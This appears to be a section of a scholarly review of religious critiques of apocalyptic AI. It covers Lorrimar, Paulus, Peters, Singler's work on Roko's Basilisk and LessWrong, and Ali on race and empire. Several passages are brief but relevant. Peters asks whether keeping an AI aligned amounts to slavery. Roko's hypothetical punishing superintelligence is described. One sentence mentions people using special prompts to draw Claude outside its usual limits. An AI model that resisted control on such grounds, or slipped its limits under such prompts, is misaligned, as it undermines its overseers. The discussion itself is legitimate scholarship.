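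Some of the evidence comes from ordinary language. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people build abstract ideas out of physical experience. We call a welcome warm because being held warms us, and we say prices rise because the level in a glass rises as we fill it. Brain imaging suggests that mental tasks involve many structures at once, in patterns that don't fit neat modules. Lorrimar also draws on robotics, where some researchers have found that machines process information better when they can move and sense their surroundings. She notes the irony that transhumanists hope to leave the body behind while AI researchers they consider allies are building bodies for machines.

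In *Mind Children*, Moravec dismissed the machinery that supports the mind's pattern as "mere jelly". If Lorrimar is right, that machinery does some of the thinking. A mind in a computer might still be a mind, but not a human one, and it might lose its understanding of stories and worship, which people understand partly through their bodies.

Lorrimar reports a reply from Kurzweil and Bostrom, who would give the uploaded mind a simulated body with the same sensations. The mind would also remember having had a body, much as people who go deaf late in life keep their speech. This narrows her argument a good deal, to the claim that an upload would need a very good body and that nobody knows how good. Her example of AI's difficulty with stories is also out of date, because language models without bodies now follow stories well. She had anticipated part of the answer, which is that such systems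 learn about bodies second-hand, from text written by people who have them.

Lorrimar draws more cautious conclusions for Christians than Herzfeld does, and doesn't think theology forbids uploading. The imperishable body Paul describes would also be drastically different from the present one, so in her view theologians can't dismiss a strange new body as foreign to their religion. She would rather they studied how worship and belief might change with such a body.

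### Paulus and the uses of Revelation

Michael Paulus goes further and recommends apocalyptic thinking. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination*, a lecture at Seattle Pacific University, Paulus (2022) agrees with Geraci that visions of AI draw on Jewish and Christian apocalypses. But he argues that they take too little from them, focusing mostly on the end of the world and neglecting the older meaning of "apocalypse", an uncovering. For Paulus, the apocalyptic imagination is a way of interpreting reality that uncovers what lies beneath it and leads to "a new and hopeful view of the world".

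He applies it by reading biblical stories alongside the history of information technology. At Babel, people build a tower to make a name for themselves, and God confuses their language. Paulus follows the biblical scholar Walter Brueggemann in reading the story as an attack on self-serving power, not on cities or technology as such. He says AI, like a city, can become oppressive and then needs people to correct it. He also worries that companies use AI to capture people's attention, and with it their ability to reflect on what they want. The lecture ends with an "apocalyptic scorecard" for assessing real and imagined futures with AI.

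Herzfeld and Tirosh-Samuelson see apocalyptic AI as a competitor to religious hope, but Paulus thinks that AI might take part in the "new creation" that Revelation promises. His argument assumes that Revelation is a trustworthy guide to a good future, which limits the argument to Christians, and that human tools can contribute to that future. Christians may well dispute the second assumption, because in Revelation the new Jerusalem comes down from God rather than being built by people. Paulus also uses "AI" for any automated data processing, including that of a robot vacuum cleaner, so his method is better suited to judging everyday software than to judging predictions about superintelligence.

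### Peters on salvation and extinction

Ted Peters, who interviewed Herzfeld and Tirosh-Samuelson, is a Lutheran pastor and an emeritus professor in Berkeley. He treats the religious and technological hopes as answers to the same question. In *Radical Life Extension?* (Patheos, 2024), he gives readers boxes to tick for natural death, radical life extension, cybernetic immortality and resurrection.

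Peters (2025), in *Technological Salvation?*, takes the phrase "ideology of technological salvation" from the physicist Adam Becker. Becker argues that global warming, inequality and the danger of nuclear war are social problems, which more intelligence won't solve. Peters thinks that Becker, though not a theologian, has noticed what Christians call sin. Peters also argues that people who trust technology to protect them from every danger have made an idol of it, and he quotes John Calvin's remark that human nature is "a perpetual factory of idols".

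Peters has also written about extinction. Molhoek and Peters (2024), in *Hopes and Hazards of Artificial Intelligence*, treat the singularity and the fear of an AI takeover as separate questions. They say that a takeover sounded like fantasy thirty years ago but now looks realistic to some experts. They list Kurzweil among the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction, so the best-known optimist evidently saw no conflict between hoping for the singularity and warning about extinction. The usual remedy is alignment, which means keeping AI systems to human goals and values. Molhoek and Peters support it but doubt that it will be enough, because some of the humans in control will be wicked.

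Peters (2025), in *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*, starts from the same statement but asks whether strict safeguards would prevent people from ever learning if a machine could become a self. He also wonders whether forcing such a machine to stay aligned would be a kind of slavery. He leaves the question open, though Herzfeld, whom he quotes, thinks treating a computer as a person is a "category error". Peters can consistently warn against worshipping machines and still ask whether they might deserve respect, but his concern for the machines makes him an uncertain ally for anyone who wants AI kept under tight control.

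### A standard the AI writers never accepted?

Moravec and Kurzweil never promised what the Apostles' Creed promises. It can seem unfair to fault them for leaving out the sacraments, or to accuse them of idolatry when they don't believe in the God an idol would replace.

These critics are often speaking to their own communities, which partly answers the objection. Peters asked Herzfeld whether there could be a Lutheran transhumanism, and Lutheran teaching is the right standard for answering that question. The standard varies even among believers. Tirosh-Samuelson reports that the Mormon Transhumanist Association supports the movement on theological grounds, because Mormons believe that human beings can progress towards godhood. In *The algorithm and the almighty*, Madero (2025) notes that theologians could see the singularity either as part of God's plan or as an attempt to replace God.

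Some transhumanists have also invited the comparison. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge predicted that technological immortality "will put religions largely out of business", so it is fair for religious people to examine that promise. Sherbert (2024) argues in a doctoral dissertation that transhumanists keep Christian structures of thought without recognising them. Even if that is true, transhumanists don't have to meet Christian standards, since people may drop part of what they inherit.

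The better reply is that several of the arguments use the AI writers' own standard. Kurzweil wants the person to survive uploading, and Herzfeld's question about copies and Lorrimar's evidence about bodies bear on whether that would happen. Becker's point about social problems doesn't depend on theology either. These arguments don't prove that uploading is impossible, but Kurzweil has to answer them, while he can ignore the charge of idolatry because it can persuade only people who already believe in God.

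### People who only warn

Most of this criticism doesn't apply to someone who only says that AI may kill everyone. A person who fears a machine isn't relying on it for salvation, and may have no interest in uploading their mind. The 2023 statement, for example, made no promises about what AI would bring.

The criticism does apply when a warning comes with a promise of salvation. Becker sums up the ideology that Peters attacks as "Align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest." On that view, AI is a threat that becomes the saviour once its makers have aligned it. Peters objects to the promise but takes the threat seriously, since he too wants AI kept in line with human values.

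Herzfeld comes closest to criticising the warning itself. In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she compares AI to movements that expect rescue from outside in times of stress, and says that people project both hopes and fears onto it. Asked whether AI will save us or destroy us, she answers "probably neither", which is a forecast rather than a judgement about salvation. The forecast fits her view that machines as versatile as the human brain are many years away, if they ever come. Recent progress in AI has made that view much harder to hold.

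Tirosh-Samuelson has meanwhile begun to sound like the people who warn about AI. In Peters, Tirosh-Samuelson and Gouw (2026), *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson*, she calls AI the triumph of transhumanism, says that it "spreads destruction and death", and expects human-machine hybrids to make biological humans obsolete unless someone intervenes. Arvin Gouw, a medical researcher who also writes theology, replies that she conflates very different things, such as software for diagnosing cancer and the replacement of the species. He adds that she faults transhumanists for believing in inevitable progress while telling an "equally inevitable narrative of destruction" herself. This is a little unfair, because she asks for regulation and for taxes on technology companies, and she ends with the command in Deuteronomy to choose life, which would be pointless if the outcome were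 fixed.

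## Singler on hope and despair about AI

Scholars of religion were discussing extinction by AI well before the warnings of 2023. In April 2018 they met for two days at the Panacea Society in Bedford for CenSAMM's *Conference on Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalypse*, which covered both hopes and fears. Geraci gave the first keynote, on why so few people in India championed the ideas of Moravec and Kurzweil. David Gamez, a computer scientist, argued that computer errors were much more likely than a conscious machine to cause an apocalypse. Beth Singler, an anthropologist then at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge, gave the second keynote, on fear.

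*Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, published four of the papers in 2019, including Singler's, Lorrimar's on embodied minds and Ali's on race. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson observed that many people now thought about AI in terms of last things, including "the potential for human extinction". They could point to newspaper stories about Stephen Hawking's 2017 warning that AI might replace humans altogether, and about Elon Musk's fear of an immortal AI dictator, which the *Washington Post* reported on the second day of the conference. But they still described the apocalyptic pattern with Geraci's four features, the last of which is that people become immortal. They didn't say whether the pattern fits someone who expects only extinction.

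### A conference and a forum

Singler's paper compares people who expect AI and related technologies to perfect human life with people who expect machines to dominate humans and make their lives bad. She calls the first attitude existential hope and the second existential despair. She uses "existential" mainly to mean concerned with human existence, as in "existential risk".

The hopeful group was a student-founded philosophical society. It had 681 members on Facebook, but fifty or sixty people came to its two-day conference at an old British university in March 2016. Singler joined the discussion group for newcomers, although she already knew the ideas. Most attendees were white undergraduates studying philosophy or the sciences, and on the first day she counted four men for every woman.

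The society was looking for a single rule to guide every other ethical decision. A speaker whom Singler calls E said that people had a duty to end suffering in every being that can feel. E thought that evolution had left people greedy and discontented, and that technology could reset their moods so that they were happier from birth. The audience brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel in which a drug keeps the lower classes content. E replied that low moods go with subordination and defeat, so happier people would be more active citizens and power in society would shift. The discussion moved on to whether people who no longer suffered or died would still be human, and to a future in space that would make the Earth disposable.

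Singler recognised Geraci's pattern here. The posthuman bodies correspond to the purified bodies of the ancient texts, and a convergence of AI with biotechnology, nanotechnology and brain science replaces God's intervention in history. She told the newcomers' group that its search for an ultimate ground of the good sounded rather like talk about God, which the others strongly denied.

To study despair about AI, Singler turned to LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded for people who want to reason better. She mostly read without posting. The forum's users are largely secular (in a 2016 survey, 84 per cent of those who answered a question on religion held no religious views). They often discuss how to give a superintelligence goals that suit humanity.

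### Anxiety on both sides

Singler calls her method an "anthropology of anxiety". The researcher looks for moments when people are afraid, describes the form the fear takes, and asks which ideas in the surrounding culture gave it that form. One of her examples comes from the Druze, a Middle Eastern religious community that believes in reincarnation. A Druze child who is afraid of water may say that he drowned in a stream in an earlier life. A doctor who had never heard of the belief could diagnose a phobia but wouldn't know what the fear meant to the child. Singler thinks scholars should study fear of AI in the same way.

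Singler found plenty of anxiety about AI online. In October 2018 the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas leaping over obstacles. People on Twitter responded with jokes, memes and references to Skynet, the computer system that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films. LessWrong's users write at much greater length and argue like philosophers, but Singler found anxiety in their discussions too.

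Singler also finds unease about the present among people who are hopeful about AI. E considered the present amount of suffering intolerable, and told an audience of young academics that they should "not just be writing articles in journals". Kurzweil has promised that people will be funnier, sexier and better at music once they connect their brains to computers, which suggests that he is somewhat dissatisfied with people as they are. Singler sees both hope and despair as responses to this unease.

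This is close to the alienation that Geraci found in the robotics books, and it helps explain how someone like Altman can publicly express hope and fear at the same time. But the claim is hard to test. Any proposal to improve life assumes that something is wrong with it, so a scholar who looks for anxiety behind a hope will always find some, even behind a campaign for clean drinking water. The claim would be more informative if Singler had compared her transhumanists with a hopeful group that was not especially anxious.

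### Roko's Basilisk

Singler's main example of despair is an argument that a LessWrong user called Roko posted in July 2010. Roko imagined a future superintelligence that wanted to do as much good as possible. The sooner it existed, the more suffering it could prevent, so it would want people in its past to build it quickly. It couldn't reach back in time to force them, but it could adopt a policy of punishing anyone who had known that it might exist and hadn't helped. People who foresaw this policy would then have a reason to help. They couldn't escape by dying, because the machine could torment a simulated copy of a dead person for ever. The argument became known as Roko's Basilisk, after a mythical creature that turned anyone who saw it to stone, because only people who had heard of the machine were in danger.

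Singler (2016) recounts in *Don't Read This Post* that Yudkowsky banned the subject about four hours later, writing that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". The ban lasted more than five years and made the argument famous. According to the Alignment Forum's short reference page *Roko's Basilisk*, most users had rejected the argument. They objected that once the machine existed, punishing people could not make it exist any sooner, so it would have no reason to carry out the threat. Yudkowsky later said he had been shocked that someone would publish an idea that, if true, would endanger everyone who read it. He said he had never meant to say that Roko was right.

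Some of the forum's users noticed the religious parallels themselves. They compared the argument to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century philosopher, reasoned that it is prudent to believe in God because a believer risks little and may gain eternal happiness. AI and Faith's *Review and Response for Religion and Artificial Intelligence by Dr. Beth Singler* mentions one commenter who had learned the same thing in Sunday school, that God punished people who heard his word and didn't believe it.

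In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017), Singler treats the episode as a case of implicit religion, meaning religious patterns in activities that people regard as secular. The forum's users wanted to perfect human reason and saw religion as its opposite. Singler explores how they maintained that boundary while some of them worried about a powerful being that would punish them after death.

The Basilisk also includes the judgement of the dead that is missing from Moravec's and Kurzweil's books. Roko's machine would treat people according to what they had done after hearing of it, which makes the Basilisk closer than the robotics books to the angel's prophecy in 4 Ezra. It is less like the 2023 statement on extinction, because a machine that torments people for ever has to keep them, or copies of them, in existence.

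Singler's account of the argument's purpose is less reliable. She presents it as pressure to help build the machine, and reports accusations that it was a way to raise money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. But GreaterWrong's *Roko's basilisk* explains that Roko was arguing against Yudkowsky's idea of what an ideal AI would aim for, on the grounds that nobody should build such an AI if it would torture people. When another user remarked that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side.

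Despair over the Basilisk was also uncommon. In the 2016 survey, 5 per cent of the users who gave an opinion called the argument correct, and another 23 per cent accepted it but thought its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. About a fifth of respondents had ever felt anxious about it. Among those who reported how long they had worried, nearly nine in ten had never worried for more than an hour at a time, though four people had worried for years. People who were badly affected might have avoided the survey, so the true figures could be higher. Even so, the Basilisk is better evidence of what a few people can fear than of what the forum believed. It remains a favourite example, as in Isbrücker's (2024) paper on AI and the apocalyptic imagination, *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater*.

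### Mind out of place

To explain why AI frightens people, Singler borrows from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as "matter out of place". Soil from a flower bed becomes dirt on a carpet because it has crossed one of the lines that people use to keep their world in order. Singler suggests that AI is "mind out of place". People expect minds in humans and perhaps in animals, and they feel uneasy when they seem to meet one in a machine. The Basilisk crosses a further line because it already influences what people do, although it doesn't exist yet.

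She combines this with the idea of liminality, which anthropologists first used for the middle stage of a ritual. An adolescent halfway through an initiation is no longer a child and not yet an adult. AI keeps changing, so people can't decide which category it belongs in, and Singler thinks this adds to their anxiety. In the summary of her lecture that CenSAMM published, she says the unease may also be useful, as a "precautionary survival mechanism".

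The idea fits the reactions of people who saw the Atlas robot move like an athlete and wrote that they were scared. It fits the arguments about extinction less well, because Bostrom's paperclip machine would be just as dangerous to someone who thought of it as a mindless tool.

The idea doesn't explain hope either. During the student society's conference, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo was playing the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. One of the speakers had bet another academic on when a machine would win such a match, and was pleased to have won. A Twitter user who watched AlphaGo's second victory wrote, "NOW I'm scared." Both had seen a machine succeed at something only human minds had been able to do, so surprise alone can't explain why only one of them was frightened.

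### Prophecy as a call to act

In her Bedford lecture, Singler distinguished the prophetic from the predictive. A prophet predicts, as a weather forecaster does, but also tells people what is wrong with them and what they must do to bring a future about or prevent it. She argues that apocalyptic talk about AI is prophetic in this sense, and that scholars should therefore study what people do because of it as well as its content.

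Singler's main example is a pledge from effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with LessWrong and whose members try to work out how to do the most good with the resources they have. People who take the pledge promise to give at least a tenth of their income, for life or until they retire, to whichever organisations can use it best. The promise isn't legally binding, but they can opt into a yearly assessment of their giving. Singler calls the practice "secular tithing". She adds that for people who expect a superintelligence to do more good than anything else could, paying for its creation is the logical choice.

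The pledge shows that people in these circles will act on their beliefs at some cost to themselves, but it doesn't mention AI, and someone can keep it by paying for mosquito nets. A Twitter exchange from June 2018 is more relevant because it includes a decision, though a hypothetical one, that depends on a belief about AI. One person wrote that they would choose not to have children if an AI like Roko's were going to make every child suffer unspeakably.

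### What two cases can show

Singler chose her cases because they illustrate hope and despair, so they can't show how common either attitude is. They are good evidence that people who reject religion sometimes think in ways that resemble it. The transhumanists denied the comparison with religion when Singler raised it, while some LessWrong users had made it themselves.

The contrast between the two groups is weaker. Both consist largely of young, white, secular men who enjoy philosophy, and transhumanist ideas circulate in both. Some LessWrong users are also hopeful and expect a superintelligence with the right goals to do enormous good. If Singler had picked a different thread, she could have used the forum as her example of hope.

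She also studied the groups under different conditions. She spent two days with the transhumanists in person. The row over the Basilisk was more than five years old when her project began, so she reconstructed it from the surviving posts. A speaker at a friendly conference and an anonymous user in a quarrel may sound different for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

Neither case is mainly about the claim that AI may kill everyone. Singler mentions Yudkowsky's work on making a superintelligence safe, but her detailed example of despair is the fear of being tortured by one. In her 2019 paper, she therefore extended Geraci's comparison from hope to fear without testing it on a straightforward warning of extinction.

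### After the warnings of 2023

Singler later moved to the University of Zurich. In *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, Singler and Eiviler (2025) review Singler's publications from 2022 to 2024. They note that concern about existential risk began among small groups of technologists and philosophers and now shapes policy discussions "at the highest levels".

Singler responded to the statement on extinction within months, in a short essay for Campbell and Cheong's *Thinking Tools on AI, Religion & Culture* (2023), a collection by women who study religion, media and technology. In 2019 she had wanted to understand why people were afraid of AI, but in this essay she asked whether they should be and offered readers ways to question what they were hearing. She describes existential risk as a story about a "god-to-come" that only certain people can placate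 and control, and observes that the same people want to guide how governments regulate AI.

The essay compares the split between two camps of AI researchers to a religious schism. One camp fears extinction, while the other studies present harms such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. Singler likens the first to believers who wait for the end and the second to believers who work in the here and now. She also mentions the Millerites, nineteenth-century American Christians who neglected their harvest because they expected Jesus to return. That comparison doesn't fit the company heads who signed the statement well, since they kept building AI as fast as they could.

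Singler and Eiviler go further and call the statement "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts a technology's exaggerated publicity and so helps to spread it. They also call it the "pause letter", confusing it with an open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The May statement didn't ask anyone to stop, so a company head could sign it at no cost to the business, whereas a pause would have been expensive. This difference supports their criticism, but their mistake obscures it.

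In *Deus in Machina*, an interview with the futures magazine Farsight, Singler describes herself as "methodologically agnostic" about the gods that people believe in. Staying agnostic about extinction is harder, because anyone who calls a warning hype is judging that the danger is smaller than the warning implies. The study of religion can't supply that judgement about AI.

In the same interview, she uses the term "epistemic osmosis" for the way futurists absorb old religious ideas from the culture around them. She thinks most of these ideas come from Western European Protestantism. The process is plausible, but showing that it happened in a particular case would require evidence of what the person had read or heard.

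Singler's textbook, *Religion and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers much more than apocalypse. As AI and Faith's reviewer explains, the first half is about how religious groups reject, adopt or adapt to AI, and includes the mechanical elephants that have replaced live ones in some Hindu rituals. The Basilisk, now one of twenty case studies, appears in the second half, which deals with transhumanism and new religious movements.

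The transhumanists of 2016 denied that they were talking about anything like God, but some of Singler's more recent subjects say openly that they have found one. In *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, an essay from mid-2025 or later, Singler reports that every week people send her examples of spiritual beings that someone claims to have met in a chatbot. In 2023 Matthew Watkins and Jessica Rumbelow discovered that certain odd strings of text made a language model give unnerving replies. One string, "leilan", seemed to produce messages from a goddess of light, and a small community has formed around them. Unlike Roko's readers, who feared a future machine, these believers think a godlike AI already exists and is talking to them.

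Singler also worked with Murray Shanahan, a cognitive robotics researcher at Imperial College London, to study people who use special prompts to draw Anthropic's chatbot Claude into conversations outside its usual limits. Some of them believe in "hyperstition", the idea that believing something can make it true. They address the AI as if it were already benevolent, hoping to make it so. This is a better example of prophecy as action than the giving pledge, because they are acting on a belief about AI by talking to the AI itself.

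Singler writes that she herself moves between hope and despair depending on the issue. Her own objections to AI are its harm to the environment, its reliance on exploited labour and its use of authors' work without their consent. She thinks she may be "closer to the apocalypse fearing AI Doomers" about machine-written text, which she says is spreading through the internet like bindweed and strangling human expertise. This is a serious worry about the future of knowledge rather than a fear that AI will kill everyone.

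## Ali on race and empire in apocalyptic AI

Singler recorded that most people at the students' conference in 2016 were white. Syed Mustafa Ali of the Open University argued in 2019 that an explanation of apocalyptic AI should begin with facts like this one. He thinks Geraci correctly described the religious pattern in the robotics books but missed much of what sustains it because he left out race and empire. Ali also applies his argument to talk of existential risk, which Geraci's book was not about.

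Ali works from critical race theory, the study of how institutions create and maintain racial inequality, and from decolonial thought, which is based on the view that the ways of thinking behind colonial rule survived the end of the colonies. He adopts the scholar of religion Vincent Lloyd's principle that race and religion are so entangled that nobody can study one properly without the other. He uses "apocalypticism" in something close to its everyday sense, to mean the belief that the world will end very soon, usually in a catastrophe. A bare warning of extinction therefore counts as apocalyptic for him, but would not for Collins.

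### Whose religious concerns?

Geraci wrote that Apocalyptic AI reflects "many of our traditionally religious concerns", and Ali asks whom "our" includes. Geraci had said that his method called for attention to class, gender, ethnicity and much else, but that he would leave most of these aside. Ali found only two references to race in the works he consulted. He argues that the result describes something Western but reads as if it were about everybody. He calls this a "Eurocentric universal", a term he takes from the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein.

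Ali's main example is the purified body. He accepts that the robotics writers rank mind above body, but points out that the body's skin is one of the chief marks by which people assign race. Geraci wrote of a body purified "of its humanness" without asking whose bodies Europeans had regarded as less than human. Ali also cites Dilan Mahendran, who argues that the modern West associated race with the body and computation with reason, and treated reason as the mark of a full human being. If Mahendran is right, a mind made only of computation takes a Western ideal of the human to its limit.

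Ali's complaint about universality is partly unfair to Geraci, whose comparison with Japan treats the apocalyptic pattern as Jewish and Christian. Both therefore agree that the pattern is local. Ali does add that Western Christians also used their religion to rank other peoples, which a book about that religion's influence might have mentioned. Ali's point about skin is weaker. Moravec's remark about "mere jelly" applies to every brain, and a reader could imagine an uploaded mind as a white person in disguise or, just as easily, as a person without a race. Ali quotes neither Moravec nor Kurzweil on the question.

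### The missing enemy

Ali's second objection is that Geraci leaves out Islam. Geraci discusses the Islamic world mainly as a source of old ideas about alchemy and artificial humans, and gives more attention to Buddhism, Shinto and Hinduism. Following the historian Tomaž Mastnak, Ali argues that Western Christians came to think of themselves as one community largely by opposing Muslims, above all in the Crusades, which began in 1095 and gave later conquerors a model.

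The best evidence for this objection concerns the Antichrist, the great enemy whom many Christians expect before the end. Geraci cites the historian David Noble on the role technology was supposed to play in the war against the Antichrist, but he leaves out Noble's account of whom Christians had in mind. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk, identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who took Jerusalem from the crusaders in 1187, as an Antichrist figure. Joachim is also often named as a forerunner of modern ideas of progress, because he divided history into three ascending ages. Columbus shared his outlook and saw himself as a messianic figure who would help free Jerusalem from the infidels. Ali concludes that one body of prophecy links crusading, the conquest of the Americas and the hope that technology will complete history.

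That is a gap in Geraci's account. But the identity of the Antichrist changed from one dispute to another, and Ali himself mentions that Martin Luther identified the Antichrist with the papacy. Moravec's books have no such enemy. If Moravec had inherited hostility to Islam with the rest of the tradition, one would expect some trace of it in them.

Ali would reply that the hostility is a background disposition that revives under certain conditions and that people may share without stating it. He distinguishes this from the political scientist Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations", which he thinks makes the conflict look natural. In Ali's view, the conflict had particular causes and has alternated with long periods of friendlier contact. He also grants Geraci's earlier point that Cold War fears of nuclear weapons affected the robotics writers, but adds that the Soviet Union was a brief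 enemy compared with Islam. But the length of a rivalry doesn't show that roboticists had it in mind in the 1980s, and the Cold War is the better documented influence for that period.

### White Crisis

Ali uses "White Crisis", a term he developed from the work of the geographer Alastair Bonnett, for recurring periods when white people see others challenging the dominance they are used to and become anxious about losing it. His examples of the literature these periods produce include Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920), Ronald Segal's *The Race War* (1966), which he finds more ambivalent, and Douglas Murray's *The Strange Death of Europe* (2017). He treats Donald Trump's election in 2016 and Britain's vote to leave the European Union as responses to the latest crisis.

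Bonnett noticed that in Britain around 1900, writers announced that the white race was in grave danger while white supremacy had its most confident public defenders. He thought the two went together. Ali sees a similar pairing in AI, which appears both as a threat to human existence and as the source of a coming age of abundance.

The comparison depends on an unusual meaning of "the world". Ali uses it for the international order that grew up after Columbus's first voyage in 1492, with the West at its centre and everyone else at the edge. For him, the end of the world is the end of that order, and people who say AI threatens humanity are expressing, at least in part, a fear for their own place at the top. He proposes reading their warnings this way whatever they say they mean. That is a large step, because they say that everyone will die, including the people treated worst under that order.

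### A line that moves

Ali uses "algorithmic racism" as a metaphor for history. The phrase usually means that a computer program treats people of one race worse than another. Ali uses it to describe how people have repeatedly been divided into higher and lower kinds, much as an algorithm can apply the same step to new material. The name for the higher kind has changed from Christian to European to white, and more recently to Western.

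Ali's central claim is that the racial boundary between higher and lower kinds of being is moving again. European colonisers counted themselves as human and the people they colonised as something less, a distinction that colonised peoples and their descendants contested with growing success. In Ali's reading, transhumanism offers a way to give up this distinction but keep the ranking, because non-white people can be counted as human if white people are going to be transhuman. Ali had already linked transhumanism to whiteness in an earlier paper, *Transhumanism and/as Whiteness*, which presents the movement as a "techno-scientific response" to White Crisis.

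Ali says that White Crisis contributes to the movement but isn't its only cause, since people wanted to reach paradise through technology long before the present crisis, and the crisis only makes the project feel more urgent. He also says that the strategy for keeping white people dominant may be "merely rhetorical", so his argument doesn't depend on anyone ever becoming transhuman. He suspects that the greater danger lies in the "smart" devices already spreading through ordinary life.

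These limits make the thesis more believable but also harder to test. The word "strategy" suggests a purpose, yet Ali identifies nobody who adopted transhumanism in order to stay dominant. In his least cautious claim, he describes the shift as a form of "race war". He supports his reading by quoting Michael Zimmerman, but Zimmerman was using "race" in the sense of running when he wrote that posthumanists see human beings as relay runners about to pass the baton to successors who will "race toward a summit".

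### What the make-up of a group explains

Ali says it is "empirically demonstrable" that the people who promote apocalyptic AI are mostly white, male and Western. He refers readers to the rhetorician Dale Carrico and to his own other work for the numbers. He illustrates the point with the March 2017 issue of the British edition of *Wired*, which was about the end of the world. An article in it called "Earth's Guardians" presented four men and two women, all white Europeans, as working to save us. Singler's fieldwork is consistent with Ali's description, and few people who know these circles would dispute it.

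The make-up of a group can help explain what its members find urgent. People who are never stopped by the police may worry less about biased police software than about a superintelligence, and a more varied group would probably list more dangers. But a group's make-up doesn't explain why its members hold one belief about superintelligence rather than another. The engineers who told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that machine minds were centuries away disagreed with Kurzweil, though they worked in much the same professional world. To show that a belief about superintelligence protects white dominance, a scholar would need evidence that it has this effect, or that people adopt it because they fear losing their position.

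The dates also fit the thesis poorly. Ali places the return of White Crisis almost fifty years after the antiracist struggles of the 1960s, but Moravec and Kurzweil published the founding texts between 1978 and 2005, in the quieter interval. Ali can answer that the crisis gave new urgency to existing ideas. In that case the urgency should rise and fall with racial politics, but the wave of warnings in 2023 came within months of the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

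A survey could test the connection more directly by checking whether white respondents who fear losing status are more drawn to transhumanism, or more afraid of AI, than otherwise similar people who don't. If they are, Ali would have the kind of evidence he lacks. Finding no difference would count against his claim about motives, though his history of the ideas might still be right.

### Warnings from outside the West

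Some people who warn of extinction are neither white nor Western. The signatories of the 2023 statement included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. That July, Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. In November, the governments of China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia joined Western ones in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction, and governments sign such texts for many reasons, including not wanting to be left out.

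Ali has considered the similar case of Indians who promote transhumanist ideas. He calls them exceptions that prove the rule and suggests that they speak regional dialects of a language that is still white. He has a point, because the modern argument about superintelligence took shape mainly in Britain and the United States, and scientists elsewhere met it in English. But an idea's origin doesn't determine what it does for the people who now hold it. A Chinese scientist who asks the Security Council to act is hardly defending white rule, even if he learned the argument from Bostrom. And if every non-white supporter counts as a speaker of a white dialect, no number of them could be evidence against Ali's thesis.

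Ali's claim would be easier to assess if it were limited to the promises of apocalyptic AI. Moravec and Kurzweil describe people becoming something greater than human, and it is reasonable to ask who would go first and what would happen to the rest. Ali's distinction between human and transhuman requires people in both groups, but in warnings that everyone will die, no one becomes transhuman.

### Geraci's reply

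Geraci responded in the same issue of *Zygon*, in an introduction he wrote with Simon Robinson. They called Ali's paper a "powerful remonstrance" about the limits of Geraci's analysis and said that it revealed the "vital importance of critical race theory" to their field. An editors' introduction isn't the place for a detailed defence of his book, and they didn't attempt one. They don't discuss White Crisis, the Antichrist or the moving line, and their summary of Apocalyptic AI doesn't mention race. Geraci thus accepted that he had left something out, but didn't say whether he agreed with Ali's alternative.

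### The "God-spot"

Ali (2024), in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, starts from Paulus's lecture on the apocalyptic imagination. He agrees with Paulus that Christian expectations of the end underlie AI, but thinks theology is the wrong way to examine them. He prefers political theology, which studies how ideas about God and ideas about political power resemble and support each other.

Its best-known source is Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party. Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever can decide to suspend the law. He also argued that modern theories of the state had turned religious concepts into secular ones, so that an all-powerful God became an all-powerful lawgiver. Ali calls this position above the law the "God-spot". Drawing on the literary scholar Jared Hickman, he argues that white people have been trying to occupy it since 1492 by acting as gods towards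 everyone else. Now that others contest their standing as the model of humanity, he says, they are trying to hold the God-spot in the form of AI.

This goes well beyond the 2019 paper. Yarden Katz, in *Artificial Whiteness*, describes AI as a tool that serves and resembles white supremacy. Ali suggests that AI is a new form of white supremacy, and asks whether anyone could decolonise it. Dan McQuillan, another critic, thinks AI is better understood as "supercharged bureaucracy" than as an apocalyptic technology. Ali doesn't deny that automated welfare systems do harm, but he thinks McQuillan's description leaves out who has the power to stand outside the rules.

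Ali's own example of that power complicates his argument. He says that powerful states, including the United States and China, have blocked a long effort at the United Nations to ban weapons that choose their targets without human control. But if China can also stand above the law, then any state with enough power can occupy the God-spot.

The article also discusses the Valladolid debate of 1550 and 1551, in which the Spanish scholars Bartolomé de las Casas and Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued over how Spain should regard the peoples of the Americas. According to Mastnak, both men reasoned with "the Turk" in mind, so the image of a Muslim enemy influenced how Europeans thought about people who had never heard of Islam. This is good evidence that religious hostility contributed to ideas about race. The debate is only distantly related to modern computing, but Ali makes most of the connection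 by arguing that computation rests on reason and that Europeans had defined reason by contrast with people they thought lacked it.

Ali reports a rival view in which white people remain the model of the human and machines take over the subhuman place once given to servants and slaves. Moravec's robots, which inherit the universe, fit Ali's own reading, while a chatbot sold as a tireless assistant fits the rival view. Ali prefers his own reading but gives no evidence that would decide between them.

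Ali also uses "apocalyptic" in its old sense of uncovering. He argues that because AI systems learn from records of an unequal society, their output can reveal that inequality. This is his most easily tested claim, since researchers can measure bias in a system's output, and it doesn't depend on his claims about crusades or gods.

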